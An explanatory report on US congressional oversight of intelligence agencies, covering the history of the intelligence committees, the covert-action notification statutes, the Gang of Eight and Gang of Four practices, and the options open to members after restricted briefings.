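# Gang of Eight notifications and the limits of congressional intelligence oversight

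## What are the intelligence committees, and why did Congress create them?

The two intelligence committees of the United States Congress, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, oversee the country's spy agencies. The Senate created its committee in 1976 and the House created its own in 1977, after newspaper stories and two congressional inquiries exposed decades of abuses. Federal law requires the president to keep both committees informed of intelligence activities, but lets the president tell only eight congressional leaders, known as the Gang of Eight, about the most sensitive covert actions. This arrangement is the starting point for asking how Congress could oversee a secret partnership between the government and an advanced AI company.

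### Secrets and who may see them

Congressional oversight means learning what the executive branch does, judging it and acting on that judgement. When members oversee a farm subsidy or a highway programme, they can draw on news coverage, published audits and complaints from citizens. They get little of this help with intelligence work because most of the information is classified. This means that executive-branch officials have decided its release would harm national security and have restricted it to people they approve. Officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. For the most sensitive programmes, they add separate access lists, so a person with a Top Secret clearance may still know nothing about them.

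An intelligence agency collects and interprets information, much of it secret, about foreign governments and other possible threats. The United States has about eighteen such agencies. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits spies abroad, the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications, and most of the others sit inside larger departments. Most of their work is gathering and analysing information. Covert action, by contrast, is government activity meant to influence conditions abroad while the government's role stays hidden. Examples include secret payments to a foreign political party and unacknowledged arms for a rebel army. The president authorises a covert action by signing a finding, a document that states why the country needs the action.

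Members of Congress don't need a security clearance. Their office makes them eligible to see classified information, though in practice the executive branch still decides what to give them. But the resolution that created the Senate committee, reprinted in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 107th Congress*, bars staff members from seeing classified material until they have sworn in writing to obey the secrecy rules and obtained a suitable clearance. The House adopted almost the same wording. Senators sit on several committees and have little time to read, so these cleared staff do most of the patient work.

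### Before 1974

Congress created the CIA in 1947 but for almost three decades had no committee dedicated to overseeing it. The armed services and appropriations committees of each chamber were nominally responsible. In practice, the CIA's director briefed their chairmen and a few senior members in short conversations that left little written record. According to the history *House Creates Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, the chairmen saw protecting the agencies' secrecy as their job.

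Some members of Congress preferred not to know everything the CIA could tell them. In 1956, the Senate debated a proposal by Senator Mike Mansfield for a joint House and Senate committee on intelligence. Senator Leverett Saltonstall of Massachusetts, who attended CIA briefings, said that agency officials were willing to talk but members hesitated to ask, and that there were things he personally would rather not hear. The Senate rejected the proposal 59 to 27. Similar proposals kept returning, and *Legislative History of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (Kaiser, 1978) traces the committee's origins to them.

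The old practice made some sense, because a secret that four or five people know is less likely to leak, and those few controlled the agencies' money. But nobody could check the chairmen, and a chairman who learned of something troubling had no colleagues to discuss it with.

### The disclosures of 1974 and the Hughes-Ryan Act

In September 1974, the reporter Seymour Hersh revealed in the *New York Times* that the CIA had spent millions of dollars working against the elected government of Salvador Allende in Chile. Congress responded by passing the Hughes-Ryan Act, an amendment to that year's foreign aid bill named after Senator Harold Hughes and Representative Leo Ryan. It cut off money for CIA operations abroad, apart from ordinary intelligence gathering, unless the president found that each operation was important to national security and reported its nature and scope "in a timely fashion"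 to the appropriate committees of Congress. The term "finding" comes from the first of these requirements.

The first condition was aimed at plausible deniability, the practice of keeping a president's approval off paper so that the president could later disown the operation. The second made notice to Congress a legal duty for the first time. Hughes-Ryan covered only the CIA, however, and a report made after an operation had begun could satisfy it. Notice initially went to six committees: armed services, appropriations and foreign affairs in each chamber. The number rose to eight once the two intelligence committees existed, with well over a hundred members among them. Officials complained that so many people could not keep a secret, and in 1980 Congress limited notice to the two intelligence committees and added the Gang of Eight exception.

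President Gerald Ford signed the act on 30 December 1974. Eight days earlier, Hersh had published a second, more explosive story, reporting that the CIA had spied on anti-war activists inside the United States, which its charter forbade. The U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities* traces the inquiry that followed to this story and to the Senate's Watergate investigation, which found in 1973 that the executive branch had steered intelligence agencies into legally doubtful operations at home.

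### The Church and Pike inquiries

On 27 January 1975 the Senate voted 82 to 4 to investigate the intelligence agencies. The select committee had six Democrats and five Republicans, with Frank Church of Idaho as chairman and John Tower of Texas as vice chairman, and it ran for sixteen months. The committee gathered its own evidence instead of relying on the chairmen's briefings. With a staff that peaked at 150, it interviewed some 800 witnesses and went through 110,000 documents, including the "Family Jewels", the CIA's internal record of its misdeeds. The agencies sometimes delivered documents late, but the U.S. Senate Historical Office describes the committee's access as unprecedented. Investigators used the internal reports to find programmes unknown to outsiders.

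The investigators found much more at home than Hersh had reported. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had run COINTELPRO, a long programme to disrupt and discredit people it considered a threat to the social order, including Martin Luther King Jr. and elected officials. The NSA had monitored telegrams and other wire traffic to and from the United States, partly through SHAMROCK, a project that relied on help from private companies. The committee also established that CIA officers had plotted to kill foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro of Cuba. Even with subpoenas, it could not establish whether any president had approved the plots, because deniability had obscured the top of the chain of command.

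The Church Committee's final report of April 1976 found that the excesses ran from Franklin Roosevelt's administration into the 1970s and were not the "product of any single party, administration, or man". The committee concluded that they had grown mainly because nobody had applied the Constitution's ordinary checks and balances to the agencies. Its 96 recommendations therefore included stronger and continuous congressional oversight. The CIA's retrospective *A Look Back The Church Committee Meets* recounts that the committee also considered a total ban on covert action, but decided against it because the country should keep some covert means of meeting extraordinary threats.

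Some critics dismissed the inquiry as a way for Church to promote himself, and he declared a run for president in March 1976. Others held that public investigation was damaging the agencies, and the murder of the CIA's station chief in Athens in December 1975 drew attention away from the abuses. Tower accepted that excesses had occurred and that Congress should be more involved, but warned against restricting the president unnecessarily. Ford wanted the committee to publish only a summary, but it released six volumes and 2,702 pages, according to the Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021).

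The House inquiry went worse. It began in February 1975 under Lucien Nedzi of Michigan, who already led the armed services subcommittee on intelligence. In June, members learned that the CIA had briefed Nedzi on the Family Jewels in 1973 and that he had not told them. The case showed the weakness of the old system. The CIA had informed Congress by telling one member, and nothing had happened for more than a year. In July the House replaced the panel with a new one under Otis Pike of New York. Pike's committee asked what intelligence cost and how often it had failed to foresee events, and it fought the Ford administration over documents for months. In January 1976 the House voted 246 to 124 to withhold the finished report until the president had cleared it. The *Village Voice*, a New York weekly, printed large parts of it anyway.

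### How Congress built the two committees

The Senate came close to creating a much weaker committee. According to the Congressional Research Service, its Rules Committee voted 5 to 4 in the spring of 1976 for a version that could investigate and issue subpoenas but had no power over legislation or budgets. A compromise on the floor restored those powers, and the Senate adopted the resolution on 19 May by 72 votes to 22. The House did not pass its own resolution, *H. Res. 658* (1977), until July 1977. It borrowed most of the Senate's text, with some differences in membership.

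| As created | Senate committee (1976) | House committee (1977) |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | 15 | 13 |
| Party balance | Eight majority, seven minority | No ratio in the resolution |
| Reserved seats | Two each for members of Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary | At least one each for members of Appropriations, Armed Services, International Relations and Judiciary |
| Limit on continuous service | Eight years | Six years |
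| Members without a vote | Majority and minority leaders | Majority and minority leaders |

The reserved seats gave the older committees, which were losing jurisdiction, a share in the new ones. The party balance on the Senate committee is more unusual. The majority gets one more seat than the minority, whatever its margin in the full Senate, and the senior minority member is a vice chairman who presides when the chairman is away. Senators wanted to make it hard for the committee to act on party lines. The House adopted no such protections, so its majority can give itself a larger margin.

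The Senate revised its committee's design in 2004, after the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 had criticised congressional oversight. *S.Res. 445* (Rundquist and Davis, 2004) lists the changes. The Senate removed the eight-year limit but kept the one-seat margin. It let the party leaders name the chairman and vice chairman, and let each member appoint one aide to the committee's staff, provided the aide could get a clearance. The committee has 17 members in the Congress now ending: nine Republicans, seven Democrats and an independent who sits with the Democrats. The House committee has grown to more than twenty members.

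Both committees have jurisdiction over the CIA and the intelligence activities of every other department, including those of the FBI, the NSA and the other Defense Department agencies. Their jurisdiction is exclusive only for CIA legislation. If any other bill involves matters under another committee's jurisdiction, that committee's chairman can ask for the committee to consider it too. The Senate's definition of intelligence activities includes covert operations and gathering information on foreign countries, but excludes tactical military intelligence that plays no part in national policy.

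Both committees can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. The Senate resolution grants this power directly, while the House resolution applies the House's general committee rules, which include it. A subpoena needs the committee's authority, so a united majority ordinarily decides whether to issue one.

The intelligence committees have only partial control over the agencies' funding. Congress funds the government in two steps. An authorisation permits a programme and usually caps its spending, and an appropriation then provides the money. The intelligence committees write the agencies' authorisations, while the appropriations committees provide the money. Under the resolutions that founded the two intelligence committees, Congress is not supposed to appropriate money for an intelligence activity that lacks an authorisation, except in stopgap funding bills.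 The 11 September commission wanted one committee to hold both powers, and Senator John McCain offered an amendment to do this in October 2004. The Senate rejected it by 74 votes to 23.

A resolution passed by one chamber sets rules for that chamber but cannot bind the president. The Senate could therefore only state its opinion that the agencies should keep the new committee "fully and currently informed", and it added that they could go ahead with an operation without informing the committee first. Hughes-Ryan remained the main law requiring reports on covert action until Congress passed broader reporting laws in 1980 and 1991.

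### The Gang of Eight in December 2026

Four members of the Gang of Eight are the top Republican and top Democrat in each chamber, one of whom is the Speaker of the House. The other four are the senior Republican and senior Democrat on each intelligence committee. As of December 2026, the Republican members are Speaker Mike Johnson, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, and the two intelligence committee chairmen, Rick Crawford in the House and Tom Cotton in the Senate. The Democratic members are House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries, Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, and Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate committee. The agencies sometimes brief only the four intelligence committee members, known as the Gang of Four, a practice based on custom rather than statute.

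Democrats won the House and the Senate on 3 November, according to Curlee's *After Good Faith* (2026), and will take control of both in January 2027. The Gang of Eight's seats come in pairs, one for each party, so the group will still have four Republicans and four Democrats, and several current members will exchange titles. Senate Democrats voted on 1 December to keep Schumer as their leader, according to MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026), so he will be the next majority leader, with the right to name the Senate committee's chairman. EconoTimes' *House Democrats Plan Probe Into Trump-Era Pressure on U.S. Intelligence Agencies* (2026) describes Himes as the incoming chairman of the House committee.

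The larger change is in the committees, where Democrats will set the agenda and have the votes for subpoenas. Himes has said the House committee will first look into retaliatory firings, falling morale and staff cuts at the agencies, according to The Straits Times' *House Democrats to investigate Trump’s handling of US spy agencies* (2026).

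## What must the president tell Congress, when, and whom?

The president must keep both intelligence committees informed of the country's intelligence activities in general, and must report each covert action to them in writing before it starts. The law allows two exceptions for covert action. The president may tell only the Gang of Eight beforehand, or tell nobody beforehand and inform the full committees afterwards. These rules are in sections 3091, 3092 and 3093 of Title 50 of the United States Code. Congress wrote the first version in 1980, rewrote it in 1991 and tightened it in 2010.

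### The general duty to inform

Section 3091 makes the president responsible for keeping the committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including any "significant anticipated intelligence activity", meaning an important one that has not begun. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), the duty extends to significant failures, illegal activities and financial intelligence. Congress took the phrase "fully and currently informed" from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence explained in its report on the 1980 law, *Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980* (1980), that agencies must volunteer information about their major policies and activities as well as answer questions.

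Section 3092, the U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, places a matching duty on the director of national intelligence, who coordinates the agencies, and on the head of every agency involved in intelligence. They must give either committee the material it requests for its work, including the legal basis for an activity. When they report an important planned activity or a serious failure, they must set out in writing the facts and why the matter is significant.

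Officials must report all this only to the extent consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods, or "other exceptionally sensitive matters". In 1980 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence accepted that this might allow officials to hold back certain details in extremely rare circumstances. It gave the example of an ally that shares valuable intelligence on condition that only the president and the CIA's director learn its source. The committees would not normally ask for the source, but they would have every right to know it if the intelligence turned out to be a fabrication that harmed the United States. The committee also wrote that the law gave officials no right to withhold information that Congress subpoenaed.

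Intelligence Community Directive 112, an internal rule, lets each agency decide which activities are important enough to report. It gives examples, such as activities that carry a significant risk of exposure and loss of life, and collection techniques that depart significantly from earlier ones. Once an agency decides that an activity is reportable, it generally has 14 days to notify the committees, as the Congressional Research Service describes. The deadline does not start until the agency makes that decision.

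Congress has since added a firmer rule for controlled access programmes, which are intelligence programmes with their own access lists. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs*, enacted in 2022, bars an agency from creating such a programme until it has notified the two intelligence committees, the two appropriations committees and the four party leaders of the House and Senate. The director of national intelligence must brief the same people on every such programme at least twice a year. An agency may not spend money from the national intelligence budget on a programme created since 23 December 2024 until it has given the notice.

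### What counts as a covert action

The stricter rules apply only to covert action. Congress first defined the term in statute in 1991, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action* (2011). The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* (section 3093) now defines it as government activity "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad", where the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". Any agency can carry out a covert action.

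An operation is a covert action only if it aims to change conditions abroad and hides who is behind it. Secretly paying a foreign newspaper to run certain stories meets both requirements. Tapping a foreign minister's telephone is just as secret, but its purpose is to gather information, so the general duty to inform Congress applies instead.

The statute excludes four groups of activity:

- gathering intelligence, traditional counterintelligence (the work of catching foreign spies), traditional measures to keep government programmes secure, and administration
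- traditional diplomatic or military activities, and routine support for them
- traditional law enforcement by American law enforcement agencies, and routine support for it
- routine support for other agencies' open activities abroad.

It also bans any covert action intended to influence politics, public opinion, policies or the media within the United States.

The military exclusion causes the most difficulty because the statute does not define "traditional military activities". The lawmakers who negotiated the 1991 act described them as activities under a military commander's control, connected with current or expected hostilities, where the American role in the overall operation is apparent or will be acknowledged. A single mission can stay unacknowledged and still fall outside the definition of covert action if the government acknowledges the wider campaign. Support for such a campaign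 can still need a finding if it is not routine. The Senate committee's examples of non-routine support included secretly recruiting or training foreigners to help American forces and secretly influencing opinion in the target country.

The classification determines who hears about an operation and when. Notice of military activities goes to the armed services and appropriations committees, often after the event. For instance, the Defense Department must report a sensitive military cyber operation within 48 hours of carrying it out. In 2018 Congress placed clandestine military operations in cyberspace within the exclusion, because its negotiators thought doubts over whether such operations needed a finding had held the department back for years. The House intelligence committee had complained of the opposite problem in 2009, finding that the department was too ready to describe intelligence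 gathering as preparation for some distant, theoretical military operation, which kept it from the intelligence committees.

### What a finding must contain

Before a covert action can go ahead, the president must determine that it is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. A finding records this determination and must be in writing, unless the country has to act before one can be written. In that case, an official must make a written record of the decision at the time and turn it into a written finding within 48 hours. A finding cannot approve something that has already happened, apart from this short delay, and it cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or any statute. No agency may spend money on the action until there is a finding.

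The finding must also name every agency that will fund the action or play a significant part in it. It must state whether the president expects to use outsiders, other than the government's own contractors, in either role.

Congress receives the finding but does not approve it. Senator Howard Baker insisted on this when the Senate set up its committee in 1976, and the 1980 law repeated that the duty to notify the committees did not create a need for their consent. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence nevertheless thought that consultation could change decisions. It cited testimony from Stansfield Turner, then the CIA's director, that the committees' reviews of findings had influenced how the agency carried out covert actions, and that this influence was "absolutely" beneficial.

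### The three tiers of notice

Under the first tier, which is the ordinary rule, the president must report a finding in writing to both intelligence committees as soon as possible after approving it and before the covert action begins. Every member of both committees may then see it.

The second tier is notice to the Gang of Eight. The president may use it after determining that limiting access to the finding is essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". The president may add other congressional leaders to the eight and must give written reasons for the limit. The statute provides no procedure for Congress to reverse the president's determination.

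The third tier covers cases where the president gives no prior notice to anyone. The president must then "fully inform" the intelligence committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why notice did not come sooner. William Colby, a former CIA director, gave senators an example in 1980. A cable arrives early in the morning offering a chance to do something of vast importance, and the reply must go out within three hours. Colby thought it would be a mistake to lose the chance just because nobody could reach the committees in time.

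Late notice must go to the full committees, even if the operation was sensitive enough to justify telling only the eight. Only paragraph (c)(2) of section 3093 allows a report to the eight to replace a report to the committees. Paragraph (c)(3) applies whenever the president has used neither of the first two routes, and it names only the two committees as recipients. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* reads the law the same way, and suggests that Congress had in mind a short period of heightened secrecy around the start of an operation. After that period, the main reason for telling only the eight is gone. The committees also need the president's explanation, because the 1980 law's drafters wanted them to judge whether the grounds for silence were valid and whether to change the law.

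The arrangement gives a president a reason to tell the eight before the action starts. If the president does so, the other committee members can be left without the details for months. Otherwise, every committee member is entitled to a full account soon afterwards. The statute sets no minimum interval between notice and action, so calling the eight an hour beforehand would apparently be enough to keep the matter among them.

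In all three tiers, the chairman of each committee must receive a copy of the signed finding. The paragraphs on reporting findings do not include the "due regard" qualification, so it limits what agencies must tell the committees about a covert action as it proceeds, but not the president's duty to report the finding.

### How the Gang of Eight entered the law

The bill that became the 1980 law had no such exception when Senator Walter Huddleston introduced it in February 1980. It would have required prior notice to both full committees every time. President Jimmy Carter's administration wanted fewer committees to receive reports but also wanted to keep the "timely fashion" standard from Hughes-Ryan.

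In April, while the Senate committee was working on the bill, American forces tried to rescue the embassy staff whom Iranian militants had held hostage in Tehran since November. Several helicopters broke down, the mission failed, and people died. Carter feared a leak, so he did not tell the intelligence committees in advance. Turner briefed them afterwards.

Most members sympathised with Carter. One senior Republican on the Senate committee said that telling more people put more lives in danger, and added, "To hell with the Congress." The committee's chairman, Birch Bayh, was furious, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications*. He thought Carter's silence showed distrust of the committee. But he suggested that future presidents could inform a special group of five or seven members "so that at least somebody in the oversight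 mechanism would know".

On 6 May the committee adopted a clause along these lines from Senator Daniel Inouye. It named eight people, and the committee approved the bill unanimously two days later. According to the committee's report, the clause would preserve secrecy in very sensitive cases and let the president consult experienced members beforehand and share the burden of hard decisions with them. It was therefore a compromise in which the president could withhold information from most of the committee but was expected to tell someone before acting.

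Huddleston, who managed the bill on the Senate floor, described the arrangement as temporary. He told the Senate that the full committees would "be fully informed at such time the eight leaders determine is appropriate", under procedures the committees would write. On his account, the president could choose to notify only the eight leaders at first, but they would decide when to inform the full committees.

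This understanding never became a working rule. The law directed the committees to establish whatever procedures they needed, but as of 2013 the Congressional Research Service found nothing in their rules that dealt with Gang of Eight notices in general. Citing a 2006 letter from Representative Jane Harman to President George W. Bush, it added that the executive branch appeared to have insisted on the procedures that did exist. Huddleston's statement is good evidence of what the sponsors intended, but it is not in the statute, and a president who wants few members informed can cite the text.

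### The 1991 standard

Congress rewrote the law after the Iran-Contra affair, in which President Ronald Reagan's administration secretly sold arms to Iran and used the profits to fund rebels in Nicaragua. President George H. W. Bush declined to sign the first version on 30 November 1990, mainly because of a sentence in its definition of covert action, according to a later report by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. A revised version became law on 14 August 1991.

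The new text kept the broad phrase "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests". Negotiators from the two chambers interpreted it more narrowly in their conference report, the House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991* (1991). As the Congressional Research Service quotes them, the president should tell only the eight about an action of "such extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life" that knowledge of it should extend to "as few individuals as possible". They expected the executive branch to apply the same standard to itself. If hundreds of officials knew about an operation, it would be hard to argue that thirty more members of Congress could not be told.

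A conference report helps readers interpret a statute, but it does not have the force of law. The Gang of Eight provision does not contain the words "risk to life", so a president who ignores that narrower standard breaks no express term of the statute.

The negotiators also tried to settle how long a president could wait in the third tier. They wrote that "in a timely fashion" meant "within a few days", though the statute still specifies no number of days. Bush had already told the House committee's chairman by letter that he expected to give notice within a few days, but that if he waited longer he would be relying on his constitutional powers. The negotiators acknowledged that they could not rule out such a claim by statute. Robert Gates, Bush's nominee to run the CIA, told senators that nobody should withhold notice for more than a few days, and that he would consider resigning if it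 went on longer.

### The 2010 amendments

The October 2010 amendments kept the president's power to restrict notice but added more conditions. An earlier House bill to give the committees control over that decision had failed. The president already had to give reasons for telling only the eight, and now had to put them in writing. The other committee members gained the right to know that a restricted notice exists and to receive a general description of it, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. The president must also record which members received the finding and on what date. Investigators can check this record if a president and a member later disagree about who knew.

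The most important addition is a review after 180 days. By then the president must either give every member of the two committees access to the finding or submit a new statement explaining why the limit remains essential. The new statement goes to the eight. The Congressional Research Service describes it as going to all committee members, but the statute does not require this. Each new statement starts another 180 days, so the White House must keep reconsidering its decision. But the law does not limit the number of renewals, so the full committees may never see the finding.

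Congress also clarified what the president must report once an action is running. The law already required notice of any significant change to a covert action and of any "significant undertaking" under an existing finding. This prevents an administration from using one broad finding to cover a series of much larger operations. Since 2010 the notice must be in writing, and the president must consider six factors when deciding whether an undertaking is significant:

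- whether it involves a significant risk of loss of life
- whether it requires wider legal authority than before
- whether it uses significant funds or other resources
- whether it triggers a separate duty to notify Congress about intelligence funding
- whether it creates a significant risk of exposing sources or methods
- whether its exposure could foreseeably do serious damage to diplomatic relations.

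The president has to weigh these factors, but no single one settles the matter.

### One covert action under all three tiers

An invented case shows how the tiers differ. On 1 March 2027 the president signs a finding that authorises the CIA to smuggle radio transmitters to opposition broadcasters in a dictatorship. The CIA will hide the American role, and the operation will begin on 15 March. In June the president decides to add weapons training for the broadcasters' guards. The training carries a significant risk of loss of life, and the president treats it as a significant undertaking.

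| Date in 2027 | Tier one: full committees | Tier two: Gang of Eight | Tier three: no prior notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | President signs the finding | President signs the finding | President signs the finding |
| 3 March | All members of both committees can read the finding | The eight receive the finding and written reasons for the limit | Congress learns nothing |
| 5 March | No further notice | Other committee members learn that a restricted finding exists and receive a general description | Congress learns nothing |
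| 15 March | Operation begins | Operation begins | Operation begins |
| 18 March | No further notice | No further notice | All members of both committees receive a full account and the reasons for the delay |
| 1 June | All members receive written notice of the weapons training | The eight receive written notice and reasons, and other members a general description | All members receive written notice of the weapons training |
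| 30 August | No further notice | All members gain access, or the eight receive new reasons for the limit | No further notice |

Some of these dates follow from the statute and others are assumptions. In the first tier, 3 March meets the requirement to report as soon as possible and before the covert action starts. In the second, 5 March is a guess at what a cooperative White House would do, because the law sets no deadline for telling the other members that a restricted finding exists. 30 August is exact, because it falls 180 days after the eight received the written reasons. If the president renews the limit that day, the next review falls on 26 February 2028. The notice about weapons training has its own review date, 28 November 2027.

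The date in the third tier is the least certain. The negotiators' reading of "a few days", counted from the start of the operation, puts it around 18 March. Under the constitutional claim that Bush reserved, the president could postpone it indefinitely.

An ordinary member of the House committee would learn about the transmitters on 3 March under the first tier and on 18 March under the third. Under the second, the member might know for years only that the president had approved something secret and, from a sentence or two, its general nature.

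### Why the Gang of Four has no basis in statute

The second tier applies only to covert action. Section 3092, which governs other intelligence activities, requires officials to inform "the congressional intelligence committees" and does not let them choose a few members instead. Yet agencies often brief only the Gang of Four about their most sensitive collection programmes. The Congressional Research Service found no provision for these briefings in the statute or in either committee's rules.

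The custom grew out of the old practice of briefing a few chairmen and senior members, which continued after Congress created the two committees. Bayh recalled that the president told him about certain matters without telling the rest of his committee. He and the vice chairman, Barry Goldwater, kept some of these to themselves and passed others on. After 1980, when the Gang of Eight became the legal channel for reporting sensitive covert actions, agencies generally used the smaller group for everything else.

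Officials who defend the practice rely on the "due regard" clause. James Clapper, as nominee for director of national intelligence, told the Senate that the clause gave him some freedom in how, but not whether, to bring an extremely sensitive matter to the committee. Leon Panetta, as nominee for CIA director, similarly wrote that where disclosure could cost lives, it might be prudent to tell only the committees' leaders at first and agree with them when to brief the other members.

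Some critics consider briefings limited to four people unlawful because no statute authorises them. Their argument is the stronger one on the text. The clause allows officials to protect certain information, and the Senate committee's 1980 explanation referred to withholding sensitive details from the committees. Neither treats briefing four people as a way to inform a whole committee. But the committees' leaders have generally accepted these briefings, which has made it hard for other members to object.

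Agencies sometimes brief the Gang of Eight about activities other than covert action, but this has no statutory basis. Dennis Blair told the Senate during his confirmation as director of national intelligence that Gang of Eight notice was available only for covert action (Cumming 2009, *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*).

Limited notice of activities other than covert action has no legal basis, so it also lacks legal safeguards. When the president restricts notice of a covert action, the statute requires written reasons, a general description for the other members and a review after 180 days. David Petraeus, as nominee to run the CIA in 2011, told senators that any limited notice had to be reconsidered within 180 days, but the statute imposes that deadline only for covert action. An agency that briefs four members about a surveillance programme therefore has no legal deadline for reconsidering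 whether to tell the rest.

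## What can a member do with what is said in a restricted briefing?

A member who hears something troubling in a restricted briefing can object during the briefing, write to the president and, as far as the statutes are concerned, tell colleagues on the intelligence committee. By custom, members take no notes, bring no advisers and discuss nothing afterwards, which makes all three harder. Going public is harder still, because the member must either win the support of a committee majority or break the chamber's secrecy rules alone.

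### How a restricted briefing works

The executive branch calls the briefing and decides whether to invite the Gang of Eight or only the Gang of Four. When time is short, officials may reach members by secure telephone. Otherwise, they often brief members one at a time, according to former officials cited by the Congressional Research Service (CRS) in 2010. CRS could not establish whether the eight had ever asked to be briefed together. A Speaker briefed alone does not hear a committee chairman's questions or the answers to them.

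In-person briefings take place in secure rooms at the Capitol or the White House. The Senate forbids discussing anything classified above Secret in a senator's own office. House policy is to keep Top Secret papers only in rooms certified to a special security standard, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026).

Officials then describe the activity aloud and take questions. The committees' staff directors have sometimes attended Gang of Four briefings, depending on the administration. Silvestre Reyes, a former chairman of the House committee, said that under President George W. Bush he could not bring a lawyer or a subject expert. "We were at a huge disadvantage," the Congressional Research Service quotes him as saying, because the administration and the agencies "called the shots".

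Members are sometimes given a document to read. In February 2026 the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, Christopher Fox, had a whistleblower's complaint hand-delivered to the Gang of Eight. An intelligence employee had alleged that, for political purposes, officials restricted a highly classified report and an agency's lawyers failed to report a possible crime. An earlier inspector general had found the first allegation not credible and could not assess the second. The members could read the complaint but could not keep it or take notes, according to a letter from the employee's lawyers at Whistleblower Aid (2026). The complaint was taken from a safe and returned to one afterward, according to the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*.

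After a restricted briefing, a member has only their memory of what was said. The committee chairmen receive a signed copy of any covert action finding, but the law does not require officials to leave a written account of what they said.

### Are the limits on members law?

The best-known complaint about these conditions came from Representative Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House committee and a member of the Gang of Eight since 2003. On 4 January 2006, she wrote to Bush about an NSA surveillance programme he had just acknowledged. Harman (2006) said that Gang of Eight members "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel" or discuss what they heard with committee colleagues, and argued that this is why the law requires briefings for the full committee. She also said that the programme was not a covert action and that briefing only a few members about it broke the law.

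Harman described the limits accurately, but they have little basis in statute. The Congressional Research Service found that arguably no provision restricts whether or how the committees' leaders share a restricted briefing with other committee members. Nor did it find any statutory procedure governing what cleared staff may see. It cited Harman's letter as evidence that the executive branch had insisted on the existing procedures, but in the letter she listed the limits without saying who imposed them. Reyes's account is more direct evidence that the executive branch insisted on them.

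In the case of the 2026 complaint, Fox told the committees that the agency behind the underlying report would ordinarily restrict such material to oral briefings for the Gang of Eight, under longstanding guidance from its own security office.

Congress could write different rules. Section 501(c) of the National Security Act directs the president and the intelligence committees each to establish the procedures needed to carry out the reporting law. The Senate committee's 1980 report gave the example of a committee designating certain members to receive very sensitive information on its behalf. A committee could use the same kind of procedure, without the president's signature, to let those members take notes or to require them to inform the other members after a set time.

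A committee's rules bind only its own members and staff, so officials who dislike the rules can say less, and the members may not realise what is missing. Some of Congress's rules also favour secrecy. Every House member must swear not to disclose classified information except as the House or its rules allow, although senators take no such oath. The House committee's rules let the executive branch ask for limits on what staff and members from outside the committee may see.

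### A member's options

Objecting during the briefing carries the least risk. The member cannot veto the activity, but some observers argue that an administration would think carefully before going ahead over the objections of congressional leaders. Peter Hoekstra, then the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee, said in 2009 that he had complained to Bush at least once and got a policy changed. "This is nuts," he said of members who claimed they could do nothing. Nobody outside government can count such objections, because they happen in secret and members leave without notes. If an objection fails, officials can later point out that the member attended, and the member has no record of having disagreed.

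A member can write a letter, as Senator Jay Rockefeller did to the vice president in July 2003. *Jane Harman v Jello Jay Compare and Contrast* (emptywheel, 2008) reprints it. Besides Harman's 2006 letter, at least two others about gaps in what Congress had learned have become public. Hoekstra (2006), then chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, wrote to President Bush that May about the oversight of intelligence activities, among other matters. In February 2026 Mark Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the Senate and House intelligence committees, published a letter about the whistleblower's complaint. According to Senator Warner's office (2026), members of the Gang of Eight had asked for the underlying intelligence report, and officials had replied that they could not provide it unredacted.

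The president can ignore any letter a member writes about the briefing. A letter that describes the secret activity becomes a classified document that few people can read, so a member who wants to publish a letter can discuss little beyond procedure in it.

The member could instead tell the full committee. Birch Bayh and Barry Goldwater did this with a couple of matters in the late 1970s, and leaders of the House committee have at times told their own party leaders. These cases involved Gang of Four briefings. As of 2013, the Congressional Research Service still listed as an open question whether the Gang of Eight had ever decided to inform the committees of a restricted covert action. A member who did so would probably break no statute, since committee colleagues are eligible to see classified information. The member would be more likely to lose the executive branch's trust, because officials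 who think a chairman will pass everything on have a reason to tell the chairman less next time.

Members can also try to cut off money, but first they have to persuade colleagues who may not know that the programme exists.

#### Disclosure by vote

The Senate gave its committee a way to publish secrets over the president's objection. Section 8 of S. Res. 400, the 1976 resolution that created the committee, sets out the procedure for material that the executive branch supplied and wants kept secret. Point of Order's *A Closer Look at the Senate’s Procedures for Releasing Classified Information* (2014), an article on a blog about congressional law, explains the steps:

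1. The committee votes that disclosure would serve the public interest.
2. The committee consults the Senate's majority and minority leaders, then notifies the president.
3. The president has five days to object, personally and in writing, and must certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs the public interest in disclosure. If the president does not object, the committee may publish.
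4. After an objection, a majority of the committee or the two party leaders acting together may refer the dispute to the full Senate. Nobody has to refer it.
5. The Senate goes into closed session on the fourth day after the referral. By the end of the ninth day it votes in public, without debate and without revealing the information. It can approve the release, refuse it, or return the decision to the committee.

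One member cannot do any of this alone, because the first step requires a majority vote of the committee. A member who learned of a programme in a restricted briefing must tell colleagues about it before they can vote. In August 2013, the Anchorage Daily News reported that the committee had never used the provision in almost forty years. A year later, Point of Order found that the full Senate had apparently never voted under it.

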